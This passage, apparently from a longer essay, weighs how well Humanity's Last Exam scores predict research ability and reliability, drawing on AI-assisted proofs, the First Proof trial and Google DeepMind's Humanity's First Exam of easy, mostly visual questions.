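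A proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a particular function equals zero. These points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists a formalisation of the generalised hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions, among recent advances by language models. The formalisation is in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The paper also lists formally verified progress, made with AI's help, on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow.

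Results like these are much better evidence of research ability than any exam score. No answer key existed for a model to memorise or find online. HLE's reviewers would have rejected such problems, because they gave zero to any question that asked for a proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis contradicts Wolf's doubts about discoveries, at least in mathematics, but not his point about original questions, because people had posed the problem more than a century earlier.

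These results also count against Riemer and Peter's claim that, for AI, a test measures "only performance on the test itself", because AI now contributes to mathematics that no exam contains. But a few famous successes do not show how often models can solve such problems, or how strongly that ability correlates with exam scores.

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, gives a better idea of how often models succeed. In its second round, in June 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three academic systems attempted ten research-level problems from a wide range of fields. Paid experts met at Harvard for two days to mark the proofs, and accepted those with only minor flaws, as a journal might. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five problems and a system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University solved six or seven. The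 counts are uncertain because some proofs were borderline. The ETH Zurich and Aarhus system was built on ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, but could use other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it got stuck.

GPT-5.5 Pro, presumably the same model, had scored 57.2% on HLE, probably with tools. So a model at about that level could solve some research problems, which supports the view that exam skills carry over to research. The similarity between 57% and four or five out of ten means little, because a score on ten problems has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. A proper test would check whether, across many models, those with higher HLE scores also solve more research problems.

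Howlett describes strengths that would also help on HLE. The models were good at finding obscure references and at trying well-known techniques in new places. In one case a model completed an approach that the people who wrote the problem had thought of but found too tedious to pursue. But the models also produced large amounts of worthless mathematics, which people had to sort through. HLE does not measure that work. A wrong answer on HLE loses a mark, and the judge model can check it at once against the answer key. In research, someone has to work out which proof is right, unless the model writes it in a language like Lean that a computer can check.

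All of this evidence comes from mathematics, so it does not show that a model with a high HLE score could run a laboratory or, in Riemer and Peter's example, counsel a nervous client. They recommend that people who want to use AI at work test it on their own tasks, which is sound advice whatever one thinks about machine understanding. Someone choosing a model for customer service would learn little from an exam that is two-fifths mathematics.

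There is also some evidence that developers did more than train their models for this one exam. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 48.4% on HLE without tools in February 2026. At about the same time, it scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that need no specialist knowledge. Training on academic questions alone would probably not help much with those puzzles, though developers may have tuned their models for them too.

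### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, which, unlike Humanity's Last Exam, consists of easy questions. One of its 544 prompts shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The prompts come in 136 families of four closely related questions. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models to see whether they could get such questions right every time.

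On single tries, the top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time. To pass a family of four prompts on the strictest measure, a model had to answer every prompt correctly on each of four tries, for 16 right answers in all. The top five passed 85.8% of families on average, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). When one success in four tries was enough, all five scored 100%.

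Some drop is inevitable when a model has to be right 16 times. If each try had the same independent chance of success p, the share of families passed would be p¹⁶:

| Right on a single try | Families passed |
|---|---|
| 96% | 52% |
| 97% | 61% |
| 98% | 72% |
| 99% | 85% |

The top models did much better than this calculation predicts for their accuracy, so their mistakes must have been concentrated in a few families. At 97% accuracy, a model would make about 65 mistakes in 2,176 tries. If it failed 19 of the 136 families, about the average for the top five, it would have made three or four mistakes in each of those and none elsewhere. The models seem to be very reliable on most kinds of easy task but unreliable on a few.

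The table also shows why a person would not necessarily score higher than 85.8%. Someone who made a careless slip once in every 100 answers would pass only about 85% of the families. People are surprised more by which questions the models get wrong than by how many, since a person who can do advanced mathematics would not expect to have trouble counting mugs.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these questions than with text questions. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of the errors and miscounted objects 23%. Images appear in 316 of the 544 prompts (58%), so the models must have been wrong at least about twice as often on those as on the text prompts. Only 14% of HLE questions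 need an image, so a model can do well on HLE despite this weakness.

Humanity's First Exam, like HLE, is biased toward questions that models fail. A question could start a family of questions only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and the failure would seem absurd to a reader. The results therefore show that such weaknesses exist but exaggerate how common they are in everyday use. Google is inviting the public to submit more questions that models fail, so future versions are likely to have the same bias.

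These results count most strongly against treating a high HLE score as a sign of general intelligence. Answering expert questions is good evidence that a person can handle easy ones, but weaker evidence that a model can. This supports Riemer and Peter's warning about judging machines by tests designed for people. The best models could still solve every family when they had several tries, so the results do not show that models lack the relevant abilities. A single round of results also shows no trend, so it does not contradict the view that AI is improving quickly.

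Unreliability matters more when a model works through a long task on its own. If a model is right 97% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, it is more likely than not to make at least one mistake in a 23-step task. It may still succeed if it notices and corrects the mistake.

Most HLE scores come from a single try at each question, so they do not show how consistently a model answers.
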